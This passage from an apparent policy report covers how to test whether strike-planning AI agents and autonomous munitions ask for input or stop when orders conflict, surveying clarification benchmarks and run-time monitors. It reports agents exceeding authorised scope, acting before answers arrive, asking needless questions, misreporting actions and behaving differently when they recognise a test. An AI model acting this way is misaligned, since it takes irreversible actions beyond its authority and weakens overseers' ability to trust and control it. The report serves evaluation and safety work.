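To follow the translated clause, the strike-planning agent must detect that the corps order conflicts with the brigade's ban, ask someone with authority a useful question, and hold off on consequential actions until it gets an answer. Researchers have tested these skills mostly on chat questions, software repairs and office tasks. Models that do well on one skill often do badly on another.

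### Noticing that something is missing

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave 20 language models more than 35,000 questions that they should not have answered outright. Some questions lacked a necessary detail, as when someone asks for a dog's dose of a drug prescribed at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. Others had a false premise or no known answer. The researchers measured how often each model abstained, for example by saying that it did not know or by pointing out the problem.

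Abstention ranged from almost always on one of the 20 question sets to almost never on a medical set. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 abstained only slightly more often than the smallest. Another language model scored the answers and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences mean little. The models tested included GPT-4o and o1, which newer models have since replaced.

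In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested agents that repair software. They had GPT-4o shorten 500 real bug reports, leaving out important details. Each agent received either the complete or the shortened report. A neutral prompt told the agent that it could ask questions, and a stronger one told it that asking was critical to success. In the table, a missed stop means the agent did not ask about a shortened report within its first three turns, and a needless stop means it asked about a complete one.

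| Model | Missed stops, neutral prompt | Needless stops, neutral prompt | Missed stops, strong prompt | Needless stops, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

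The stronger prompt reduced both kinds of error only for Claude Sonnet 4. It made Llama ask about nearly everything. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it repairs software about as well as Sonnet 4.

If only 40 of 1,000 orders were unclear, Sonnet 4 at its best rates would ask about 33 of them and miss seven. It would also ask about 29 of the 960 clear orders.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely requested clarification when asked to answer it. Giving them retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. The agent that lists radar sites always works from retrieved reports, so it may also be less likely to ask when its orders are unclear.

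*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes a similar gap in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their internal processing distinguishes solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but their answers often don't indicate that a problem is unsolvable. Kirichenko and colleagues also found expressions of uncertainty in the written reasoning of models that then gave a definite answer. A designer might therefore get better results by having the software prompt the model, as a separate step before it acts, to check whether the order is ambiguous.

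### Asking a useful question

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 chat models on 500 simulated requests, each missing a crucial detail. Another model marked the responses out of ten and took off four points if the chat model's questions missed the most important unknown. The average score was 24.2%, and 12 of the older models scored below 10%.

Agents that operate phone apps also tend not to ask for clarification when instructions are unclear. *AmbiBench* (2026) found that most of the agents able to ask questions did so properly, but rarely. One agent scored only 2.4% on a measure of whether it asked enough questions.

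For a language model, choosing the right question can be harder than solving the problem. In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) gave models puzzles that each lacked one necessary fact and had them pick, from a list, the question that would supply it. The best models scored over 90% on school mathematics, but only 50% on logic and 47% on planning how to stack blocks. When the researchers counted only puzzles that a model could solve when given the missing fact, the best planning score rose to 54%, while logic scores barely changed.

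Newer models have replaced the ones in that experiment, but the comparison with ordinary software is still useful. A simple search program that looked ten steps ahead found the right question in 99.8% of the logic puzzles and 93.9% of the planning ones. A strike-planning agent could use search software to find which missing fact is blocking the plan.

The software agents' results depended heavily on the quality of their questions. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask about the shortened bug reports, Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 89% as many bugs as it did with complete reports, while Llama fixed 54% as many. Sonnet 4 looked through the code first and then asked roughly four questions. Qwen asked roughly six, which would add to the workload of an operator who already has a queue. Deepseek often asked for technical details that a user was unlikely to know.

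An agent may not use the answer it gets. After the user told Qwen which files to change, it sometimes searched for them again. Agents can also do worse in longer exchanges. *ClarEval* (2026) scores the questions coding agents ask. When the task's goal was missing, an agent running on GPT-5 scored 0.857 in a single exchange but 0.364 over several.

### Holding back until the answer comes

An agent can report a problem after it has done the damage. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Leading models cancelled the flight, found that no suitable seat was available, and then told the user that the rebooking had failed. The strike-planning agent would make the same mistake if it had the airspace closed before checking for restrictions near the river road.

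The researchers built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In each pair, the agent should act in one task and refuse or ask for clarification in the other, which differs in a single respect, such as a contradictory instruction or a broken tool. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts scores zero, and one that decides at random whether to act scores at most 25%.

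Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Some tasks contained conflicting constraints, like the two orders about the third radar. Others contained conflicting evidence, such as a file dated 2024 that a registry listed as 2025.

These scores understate how often the agents held back correctly, because an agent also failed a pair if it mishandled the task it should have carried out. Each model attempted each task only once. Language models generated the tasks, though three people checked a sample and each judged at least 94% of it well designed.

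The test is stricter than the original clause in that it failed agents that silently halted partway through a task. The clause allows a munition to break off its attack without explanation.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites a separate test, CAR-bench, in which leading models had a consistent success rate below 50% on ambiguous requests because they acted prematurely. It also cites a 2025 study in which agents that had named a risk often went ahead anyway.

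Some agents delay acting when they have no reason to. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested models on problems such as scheduling meetings and choosing apartments. If one action suits every possible reading of a request, the model should take it. If each reading is feasible but no single action suits them all, the model should ask which one the user means. If nothing satisfies the request, it should propose the smallest permitted change to the request's limits. Models could identify cases that needed a question or a change, but they also asked questions or proposed changes when an acceptable action was already available.

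Resolving the conflict over the third radar requires changing the limits. Both orders are clear, so asking what they mean would not help. A useful message to the operations chief would propose an exception to the ban or a later crossing for the aircraft.

### Staying within authorisation

A clear order may still leave open which steps an agent can take to carry it out. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) studies agents that complete a harmless task but also do things the user never approved. The paper notes that listing the permitted actions in the prompt makes the test too easy, because the agent can match its actions to the list without working out the limits itself.

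When the researchers removed the statement of scope, the rate of unrequested actions by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from 0.0% to 17.1%, according to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). This supports the written authorisation in the translated clause. But no officer can list every forbidden step, and the higher figure may better indicate how agents behave when the list is incomplete.

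In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, according to Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

### Why agents carry on

The explanation with the most experimental support is that some kinds of training make models more likely to give a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were trained from, so the main difference was the additional training. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, even in mathematics and science. Allowing one of them to reason for longer improved its accuracy but left abstention the same or made it worse.

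They also tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Training on example answers and on human preferences generally increased abstention. Reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check then reduced it. On questions with missing context, abstention instead fell sharply after training on example answers, perhaps because the examples included few questions of that kind.

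These comparisons are good evidence that training stages affect abstention, but they don't show why. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the rewards favour confident answers, though they did not test this by training a model with different rewards. Their experiments also covered answering questions, not taking actions with tools.

GPT-6.1 Astra fits the same explanation. It had become less likely to leave tasks unfinished but worse at staying within its limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that balancing the two was hard. One model is not enough evidence to prove that the first change caused the second, and the company still planned to investigate.

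Graders may also discourage questions. The standard version of the software test that Vijayvargiya and colleagues adapted gives an agent no way to ask, so only a finished repair earns credit. Training agents on such tasks would reward guesses that happened to work. This explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it by changing only the grader. As a step towards an alternative, *Asking What Matters* (2026) measured which kinds of missing information most affect success on software tasks, then designed training objectives around the results.

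Poorly calibrated confidence, which does not match how often a model is right, probably explains only part of the problem. Li, Kim and Wang found that models given planning puzzles tended not to choose "not sure" even when it was an option. But a model that can label a question ambiguous, or that writes down its doubts, already produces a usable warning. It needs a mechanism that makes it stop in response, such as a conformal cutoff like the one for the kitchen robots.

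### Whether newer models ask more

There is a reasonable case that newer models are better at asking for clarification when orders are unclear. In the tests by Sturgeon and colleagues, four of the newest models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81% on clarifying questions. Among the software agents, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 44% of the shortened reports with the neutral prompt, while its predecessor missed 81%. Anthropic also says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous.

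Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that in 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of its stops, the agent stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches 35% of the time, to clarify a vague request 13% of the time and to seek approval before an action 11% of the time.

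Anthropic was studying its own product, and Claude did the classifying. The company acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The data show that the agent asks more questions when work is hard, as a well-designed agent should, but they don't include how many times it should have stopped and didn't.

The improvement can also be fragile. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67% on clarifying questions in *HumanAgencyBench*, but adding almost anything to the request, even a word limit, lowered its score. Claude models' scores on a different behaviour, declining to act as a friend or adviser, fell from around 90% to between 12% and 24% in a later generation.

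Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were much newer than the models in the 2025 studies. They found that the ability to abstain was largely independent of the ability to complete tasks. Newer models probably ask more often in simple conversations, but the evidence does not support relying on general progress to solve the problem for agents that use tools.

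### From office tasks to military orders

A search of recent research found no experiment on whether models ask about unclear military orders, though armed forces may have run some without publishing them. Existing military tests mostly measure other things. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), 21 models answered 519 multiple-choice questions. The researchers counted any response other than A, B or C as a refusal, so a model that asked a sensible question would have received the same mark as one that declined to help.

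*SALUTE* (2026) tests knowledge of doctrine with questions that had to be answerable from a passage of source text, so they lack no essential information. *MA-Bench* (2026) is closer to staff work, grading operational planning against criteria taken from joint doctrine and distinguishing critical omissions from harmful proposals. A high score for a plan would not show whether the model would have noticed that two orders conflicted.

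Military orders also differ from bug reports because commanders leave gaps in them on purpose and rely on their stated intent to guide subordinates. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) cites Australian doctrine that takes this approach. An agent that asked about every missing detail would defeat the purpose of leaving gaps. It has to distinguish a choice the commander has left to it from a limit the commander forgot to state. The software experiments do not test this, because the researchers created the gaps by deleting information an expert would need.

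Mistakes are also easier to undo in most civilian work. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in a sample of nearly a million were irreversible, and that a person was involved in some way in 73%. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. A military agent may also take few irreversible actions, but these could include an order to fire.

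Some findings should carry over better to military settings because they concern how agents handle information, whatever its subject. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* cites a 2026 study in which agents acted on a claim in a file or log without checking current evidence. An agent that treats a week-old radar position as current makes the same error. Military orders usually identify who issued them and when, which makes it easier to find the right person to ask.

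How agents behave while waiting for an answer remains largely untested. In *Ambig-SWE*, a simulated user provides any information the agent requests that is in the complete report. *AgentAbstain* ends the task once the agent refuses or asks. The strike-planning agent, by contrast, would have to leave the third strike out of the plan for 20 minutes while the operations chief did not reply and the deadline approached.

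## How compliance could be tested

A test of the clause has to cover the wait for the operator's answer as well as whether the system requests one. The test rules in Section 3 of the Department of Defense directive are broad enough to allow this. They require realistic trials against "adaptive adversaries", opponents who change their methods as they learn how a weapon works. An enemy who sees one munition abandon its attack under jamming will jam the next one sooner, so trials that always used the same jammer and decoys would not meet the standard.

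Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational trials of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, defines emergent behaviour as unexpected, unprogrammed behaviour that arises when simple components interact. For example, two munitions over the same area might each mistake the other's radio signals for jamming and break off their attacks, although either would work properly alone.

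After a weapon's first operational trials, Section 3 requires further testing to check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. Each new "operating state" needs extra trials, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require repeating operational trials of the whole system. The Pentagon's director of operational testing decides when these rules apply.

### States and transitions

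The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". The munition in the worked example might have seven states: stored, flying out, searching, diving, pulling up, ditching and self-destructing. A seven-by-seven table, which the directive calls a state transition matrix, can record whether the munition can move from each state to each of the others. For example, it must be able to go from diving to pulling up, but must never go from ditching to diving.

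Testers can try every permitted transition and attempt to provoke the forbidden ones. If engineers add an eighth state, "waiting for the operator", the table grows from 49 cells to 64, and testers have to check the 15 new ones. The cell for the transition from waiting to a dive is especially important for the clause, because the munition should be able to make that transition only after a valid answer. Testers also need scenarios, because the table shows that the munition can pull up but not when it should.

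Nobody can draw up a comparable table for a language model. Its next step depends on all the text in its input, including orders, reports and the results of earlier steps. Twenty facts, each present or absent, give more than a million combinations, even with the wording fixed. A new version of the model might also respond differently to many of these combinations without adding any state that a tester could list. Section 3 covers such an update because it applies to "any further changes", but such a table would not help testers decide which tests to repeat.

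The ordinary software around the model can have a table of states. An agent could be reading, drafting, waiting, acting or halted, and the software could block every tool except reading while the agent waits. Testers could then check thoroughly that the system sends no order during that time. They would still need trials to find out whether the model enters the waiting state when two orders conflict.

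### Current Pentagon test guidance

Pentagon manuals set out what testers must do, and guidebooks explain how to do it, according to CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre. The manual on AI-enabled systems requires operational test plans to satisfy the autonomous weapons directive, including the clause, where the directive applies. It also calls for several measurements that a test of the clause would need: how often a system does its tasks correctly, how often it does things nobody intended, how fast it responds, and whether users can predict its behaviour outside the conditions it was designed for.

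Testers must keep an independent set of test data that developers never see. The data must include unfamiliar examples and allow for erroneous inputs. Once a system is in service, test organisations must support ways of monitoring it, such as automatic alerts, automatic disengagement and a return to "safer modes".

The December 2024 version of the manual does not apply to generative AI, including language models. In it, the Department of Defense promises an update when test procedures for such systems mature. The manual therefore covers a munition that recognises radars with a conventional image classifier, but not a language-model agent that plans strikes. The department had a fair reason for the exclusion, since a manual cannot prescribe methods that don't yet exist. But the Pentagon planned to deploy targeting agents within the first year of its Agent Network project, whether or not the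 test methods were ready.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers trials during development, when engineers can still change the design. It recommends applying the directive's test principles to all autonomous systems, not just weapons, which could extend them to agents outside the directive. However, it excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act", such as an agent that ranks targets for a commander. A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), is better suited to testing such an agent.

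The autonomous systems guidebook's summary of the directive reprints the rules in Section 3 but not the clause. The technique the guidebook calls failure path testing comes closest to testing compliance with the clause. Testers deliberately cause a problem, such as a network failure or an invalid input, and check whether the system recovers or at least fails "in a predictable and safe manner". They could cut the munition's radio link one second after the munition sends a question.

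The same guidebook warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, inconsistent or untestable. The clause's "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" has that problem until someone lists the constraints. The directive calls for "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that are not AI, a standard that suits a time limit or a geographic boundary better than a classifier.

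### The watchdog's findings

It is uncertain whether the Pentagon has enough people to do this work for AI. The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026) reports 378 uses of AI across the department as of February. The auditors examined a selection, including automatic target recognition and agentic AI.

In 2022 the department drew up a plan of 64 tasks for putting its ethical principles for AI into practice. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of them were still incomplete in April 2026. This affects weapons directly, because the directive relies on the plan for its definition of "robust AI" and requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with the plan.

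A council that was supposed to help the services solve problems with responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority. Officials in four parts of the department said that during the gap they had difficulties that closer collaboration could have eased. Military Times also reported that the AI office was unlikely to fill its vacancies during its reorganisation.

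Six of the ten project officials the auditors surveyed had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Testing is meant to find risks, so this is not in itself a bad sign. But Defense Secretary Hegseth said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", as KJZZ reported. A test programme with thousands of trials would have to compete with that priority on speed. The Pentagon accepted the auditors' two recommendations, on the council and on staffing, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

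### Building pairs of scenarios

To test whether the strike-planning agent follows the translated clause, testers could write pairs of scenarios, as in *AgentAbstain*, that differ in one fact determining whether the agent can meet its constraints. In one version, the third radar stands 300 metres from the river road, inside the area where the brigade has banned strikes. In the other, it stands 700 metres away. Everything else stays the same, including the officers' names and the length of the reports.

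A matching pair for the munition could use a truck-mounted radar that drives towards the eastern edge of the box in one version and parallel to it in the other. If the munition breaks off only in the first, the truck's direction is the likely reason. With the first version alone, a tester could not tell whether the munition was responding to the boundary or avoiding all moving targets.

Some pairs should differ in a fact that the system has to look for. The agent might see the radar's coordinates at once but find the brigade's ban only by opening a second file. Other pairs should differ in whether the sender of a message has authority. For example, a message lifting the ban might come from the brigade in one version and from a logistics office with no power over strikes in the other.

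Testers should run the two versions in separate sessions and in random order, so that the agent cannot compare them. They should also keep the simulation going after the agent asks for input, which existing tests of language-model agents generally don't do. The answer might arrive after 20 minutes, come from the wrong person, address a different question or never come.

### Agreeing on the right response

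The clause depends on what the commander and operator intended, so people have to decide the correct response to each scenario before the system sees it. The officer who writes the order could record its purpose in a sealed note. Other commanders would read only what the system will read, and independently mark whether the system may continue without further input. When it may not, the clause allows it either to stop or to ask the operator, so the commanders need not choose between the two. If the operator cannot be reached in such a case, the system must stop.

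Testers should measure how often the commanders agree. Suppose two of them label 200 scenarios and agree on 180, or 90%. If each marks half the scenarios "may continue", they would agree on about half by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

(0.90 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.80

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The 20 disputed scenarios are worth examining whatever the score. If most of them involve an order not to strike "near" the road, the order is unclear to people as well, and the commander should replace "near" with a distance.

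Testers can score the agreed scenarios as passes or failures and report the disputed ones separately. Dropping the disputed scenarios would make the results cleaner but would remove many of the cases where an agent most needs to ask for input. Asking is usually reasonable in these cases, since experienced officers could not settle the matter from the same text.

Mistakes in the answer key also limit what a test can measure. If each label in a set of 299 scenarios has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a perfect system has only about a 5% chance of appearing to make no errors.

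### Link quality, time pressure and deception

Testers could run each pair under 12 conditions, combining a good, intermittent or absent radio link with ample or very little time, and with or without deception. The correct response may change between conditions. For example, at minute 20 with a good link, the munition may send the operator a query about a doubtful radar and keep circling, but during a dive with no link it has to pull up.

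The system cannot detect some forms of deception, such as a false navigation signal. Leaving these cases out of the results would make the munition look better than it is, but combining them with the rest would hide how well it responds to problems it can detect. Testers should therefore publish separate figures for detectable problems and undetected errors.

A fixed list of tricks would not represent an enemy that adapts, so a team of testers could play the enemy, studying each result and trying again. The team should try to cause needless stops as well as missed ones. For example, it could fake a weather radar's signal so that the weapon stops its attack on a real air-defence radar. Because the team searches for weaknesses, its success rate does not estimate how often the system will fail in general. Random trials are better for that, though the team is more likely to find failures that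 nobody thought to include.

### What to score

A test needs several scores, because a system can improve one score by doing worse on another. The following five would cover the main ways of breaking or abusing the clause.

| Score | What testers record |
|---|---|
| Missed stops | Runs in which the system should have stopped or asked but continued |
| Needless stops | Runs in which it stopped or asked although it could properly continue |
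| Acting before the answer | Runs in which it asked, then took a consequential action before a valid reply |
| Time to stop | Time from the event that made a constraint impossible to meet until the last consequential action |
| Quality of the question | Whether the right person could make a sound decision from the message |

Testers should score compliance from records of the agent's actions, not from its own account of them. An agent may write that it is "holding the plan for approval" after it has already asked for the airspace to be closed. Testers can find that request in the airspace system's log.

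An average stopping time can hide dangerous delays. If a munition breaks off after 0.5 seconds in 19 trials and after six seconds in the twentieth, its average is under 0.8 seconds, but the six-second delay may be long enough for it to hit a bus. Testers should report the slowest results and count a stop as missed if it comes too late to prevent the harm. For an agent, the number of actions it takes before stopping may matter more than the seconds, because a single further action could be an order to fire.

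The quality of a question is harder to score. One approach is to show the agent's message to officers who have not seen the scenario and give them as much time as a real operator would have. If 90% of officers decide correctly when given the full scenario but only 60% do when given the message, the message has left out something important. This takes more effort than having another language model grade the question, but it measures whether a person can answer responsibly, as the clause requires.

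The Department of Defense manual requires testing the model within the complete system, including the people who work with it. CNAS (2025), the think tank where Scharre works, warns that technical scores for parts of a system may not match its performance in operations. For example, a model that asks excellent questions in a laboratory could still fail to get operator input at a headquarters if its messages go to an inbox that nobody monitors.

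### A system that always stops

If testers count only missed stops in a test of 299 pairs (598 runs), a munition that never attacks anything would get the same perfect score as one that attacks every proper target and breaks off every improper attack.

| System | Missed stops | Needless stops | Pairs handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stops | 0 | 299 | 0 |
| Always asks and waits | 0 | 299 | 0 |
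| Always continues | 299 | 0 | 0 |
| Stops at random half the time | About 150 | About 150 | About 75 |
| Stops when it should, with 5% needless stops | 0 | 15 | 284 |

Counting the pairs that a system handles correctly exposes the four systems that ignore the scenario, but it would be a poor basis for approving a weapon because it treats missed stops and needless stops as equally bad. A munition with 15 missed stops and no needless ones would also handle 284 pairs correctly. The department would do better to set separate limits, such as missed stops below 1% and needless stops below 10%. The limit on needless stops also matters because the directive rules out reducing failures by "never engaging targets".

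### How many trials are enough

A munition that stops in all *n* independent trials in which it should stop might still have a true rate of missed stops above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no missed stops is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the largest *p* for which this chance is still at least 5%, and for large *n* it is about 3 ÷ *n*.

If a munition misses no stops in 299 trials, testers can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%, because a munition that missed 1% of its stops would have less than a 5% chance of that result. To support a claim of "below 0.1%" with the same confidence, testers need 2,995 trials without a miss. Only runs in which the system should stop count towards these totals, so a test that pairs each one with a run in which the system should continue needs twice as many runs.

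One failure does not have to end the test, but it makes the same claim more expensive.

| Missed stops observed | Trials needed to support "below 1%" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

Testers should choose the number of trials and permitted failures in advance. If they keep testing after each failure until the results look good enough, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

A good system can also fail the test. A munition whose true rate of missed stops is 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, still has about a one-in-four chance of missing at least one stop in 299 trials. At a true rate of 0.5%, the chance is about 78%. A developer who expects to pass the shortest test therefore needs a system far better than the limit. Acceptable systems are more likely to pass longer tests that allow a few failures.

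The bound applies to the mix of conditions in the test as a whole. Spread over 12 conditions, 299 trials leave about 25 for each, and 25 trials without a failure support a bound of only about 11%. A 1% bound for every condition, including an attack with no link and little time, requires 3,588 pairs. For a software agent, that means 7,176 runs, which at ten minutes each would take one computer about 50 days, or 100 computers half a day. Labelling is harder to speed up. At three minutes a scenario, each commander would need nearly 360 hours to label all 7,176.

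Live firings are much scarcer. Even if all 22 missiles in the Brimstone trials had faced a reason to stop and stopped correctly, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 13%. Testers can recover some munitions after an aborted attack, and CNAS argues that the Pentagon should adapt its test safety rules because failures of uncrewed systems pose a different risk to human life. Recovering munitions and adapting the rules would allow more flights, but not thousands.

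The Department of Defense guidebook describes computers that run an autonomous system through trillions of simulated scenarios, but a mistake in the simulation affects all of them. If the simulated radar never turns its signal off for a few seconds at a time, a trillion simulated flights give no evidence of how the munition would respond to a real radar that does. Live trials are therefore most useful for checking whether the simulation predicts what the munition does.

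The directive calls for work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but gives no figure. The choice between 1% and 0.1% has to depend on the harm a missed stop could cause. A 1% rate might be tolerable for an agent that sends draft plans to an attentive officer, but far too high for a munition that searches near a village.

### Why a clean result can mislead

The calculation assumes independent trials. Suppose testers write 30 scenarios and make ten versions of each by changing names and times. If the system always responds the same way to all ten, the 300 trials count as only 30 independent ones, and the upper bound is 9.5% rather than 1%. In practice, responses to the ten versions will usually be partly correlated, so the bound will lie between these two figures.

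Generating versions automatically saves the commanders' time but makes this problem worse. Running the same scenario repeatedly is still useful for measuring how much a language model's answers vary, but it doesn't show how the model handles other situations. The Department of Defense guidebook makes the same point about autonomous systems in general and estimates that the possible combinations of weather, terrain, enemies and other factors can run into the billions or trillions.

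Updates are a second reason for doubt. The 299 trials are evidence about the version tested. If a supplier replaces the language model, or an officer connects the agent to a new tool, its behaviour may change in ways that testers cannot predict from the earlier results. Repeating the whole test is practical for software, but developers who see the same scenarios after every update can tune the system to them, so testers need a reserve of scenarios that developers have not seen.

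Repeated attempts also make a flawed system more likely to pass by chance. An agent with a true missed-stop rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test. If its developer submits 14 slightly different versions with this same rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 50%. A record of every attempt would let reviewers account for this.

A language model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave more carefully than it would in service. If a model recognised 80% of 299 scenarios as tests and always stopped correctly in those, only the other 60 or so would provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour. Even with no failures, those 60 would support a bound of only about 5% on its failure rate, and the testers would not know which 60 they were. If the model recognised every scenario, a clean result would provide no evidence about its behaviour in service.

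Keeping the scenarios secret stops developers from training on the answers, but a model could still notice an invented brigade or a suspiciously tidy conflict. Testers could instead run an agent alongside a real headquarters, giving it copies of genuine orders and sending its actions to simulated tools. If only one order in 100 contains a conflict, collecting 299 cases would take about 29,900 orders, or more than a year and a half at 50 orders a day. Planting realistic conflicts in the copied orders would be faster, provided that the agent could not tell them from real ones.

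Random trials of a weapon estimate its failure rate in the situations that the testers sampled, but an enemy who finds a weakness will try to trigger it every time. A missed-stop rate of 0.5% in trials could become 50% in battle if a cheap transmitter can reproduce the conditions that caused the rare failures. The enemy team's attacks therefore matter even when random trials find no failures, and monitoring has to continue after the weapon enters service.

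### Run-time monitors

A separate run-time monitor can enforce some limits during the operation, so those limits need not depend on how the main software behaves in trials. Aviation engineers use this arrangement to limit flight software that is too complex to verify completely. The Department of Defense guidebook calls it "runtime assurance" and describes a deterministic "wrapper" (one that always responds the same way to the same inputs) around the autonomous software, with authority to intervene and steer the system to a fail-safe condition.

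For the munition, the monitor could add the time needed for a dive to the time already elapsed, and block the dive if the total exceeds 40 minutes, however high the targeting software's confidence score. Near the edge of the box, if the munition's position could be wrong by 30 metres and turning away takes 60 metres, the monitor should intervene 90 metres inside the boundary. In a box of 5 by 4 kilometres, this margin puts about 8% of the area off limits, so the extra safety causes some needless stops.

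The monitor for an agent would sit between the model and its tools. It could reject messages to people outside the authorisation, requests for unapproved data and changes to the target list after a deadline. If somebody entered the brigade's ban as a line on a map, with a width of 500 metres and an end time of 16:00, the monitor could reject any strike that broke the ban. It would apply these limits even if the model reasoned that an exception would serve the commander's purpose.

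Testers can check such rules far more thoroughly than they can check a language model, because each rule uses a few numbers and has a definite answer. They should still run the main trials twice, once with the monitor on to measure how the complete system performs, and once with it off to measure how often the model breaks limits that the monitor would have enforced. A model that often breaks these measurable limits may also be breaking those that nothing enforces.

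The guidebook lists several drawbacks of monitors. They add complexity, use computing power and need their own verification. Defining a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time is "a significant challenge". A monitor also depends on accurate inputs, so false navigation signals can cause errors in both the monitor and the targeting software unless the monitor has another source of position data.

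A monitor of this kind cannot check intent written in prose. An order to strike "only while it still helps the aircraft to pass" contains no number to compare with a clock. The staff could have the monitor block strikes after the planned crossing time, but it would then allow a pointless strike if the aircraft turned back early, and block a useful one if the aircraft were ten minutes late.

Designers could use a second language model to judge such orders, although the check would no longer be simple or deterministic. Suppose the planning agent misses 2% of the stops it should make and the second model fails to catch 10% of those. If their errors are independent, the combined miss rate is 0.2%. If both models misread the same sentences in the same way, it stays at 2%. Testers would therefore have to test the two models together, and they would need 1,497 trials without a missed stop to support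 a claim that the combined rate is below 0.2%.
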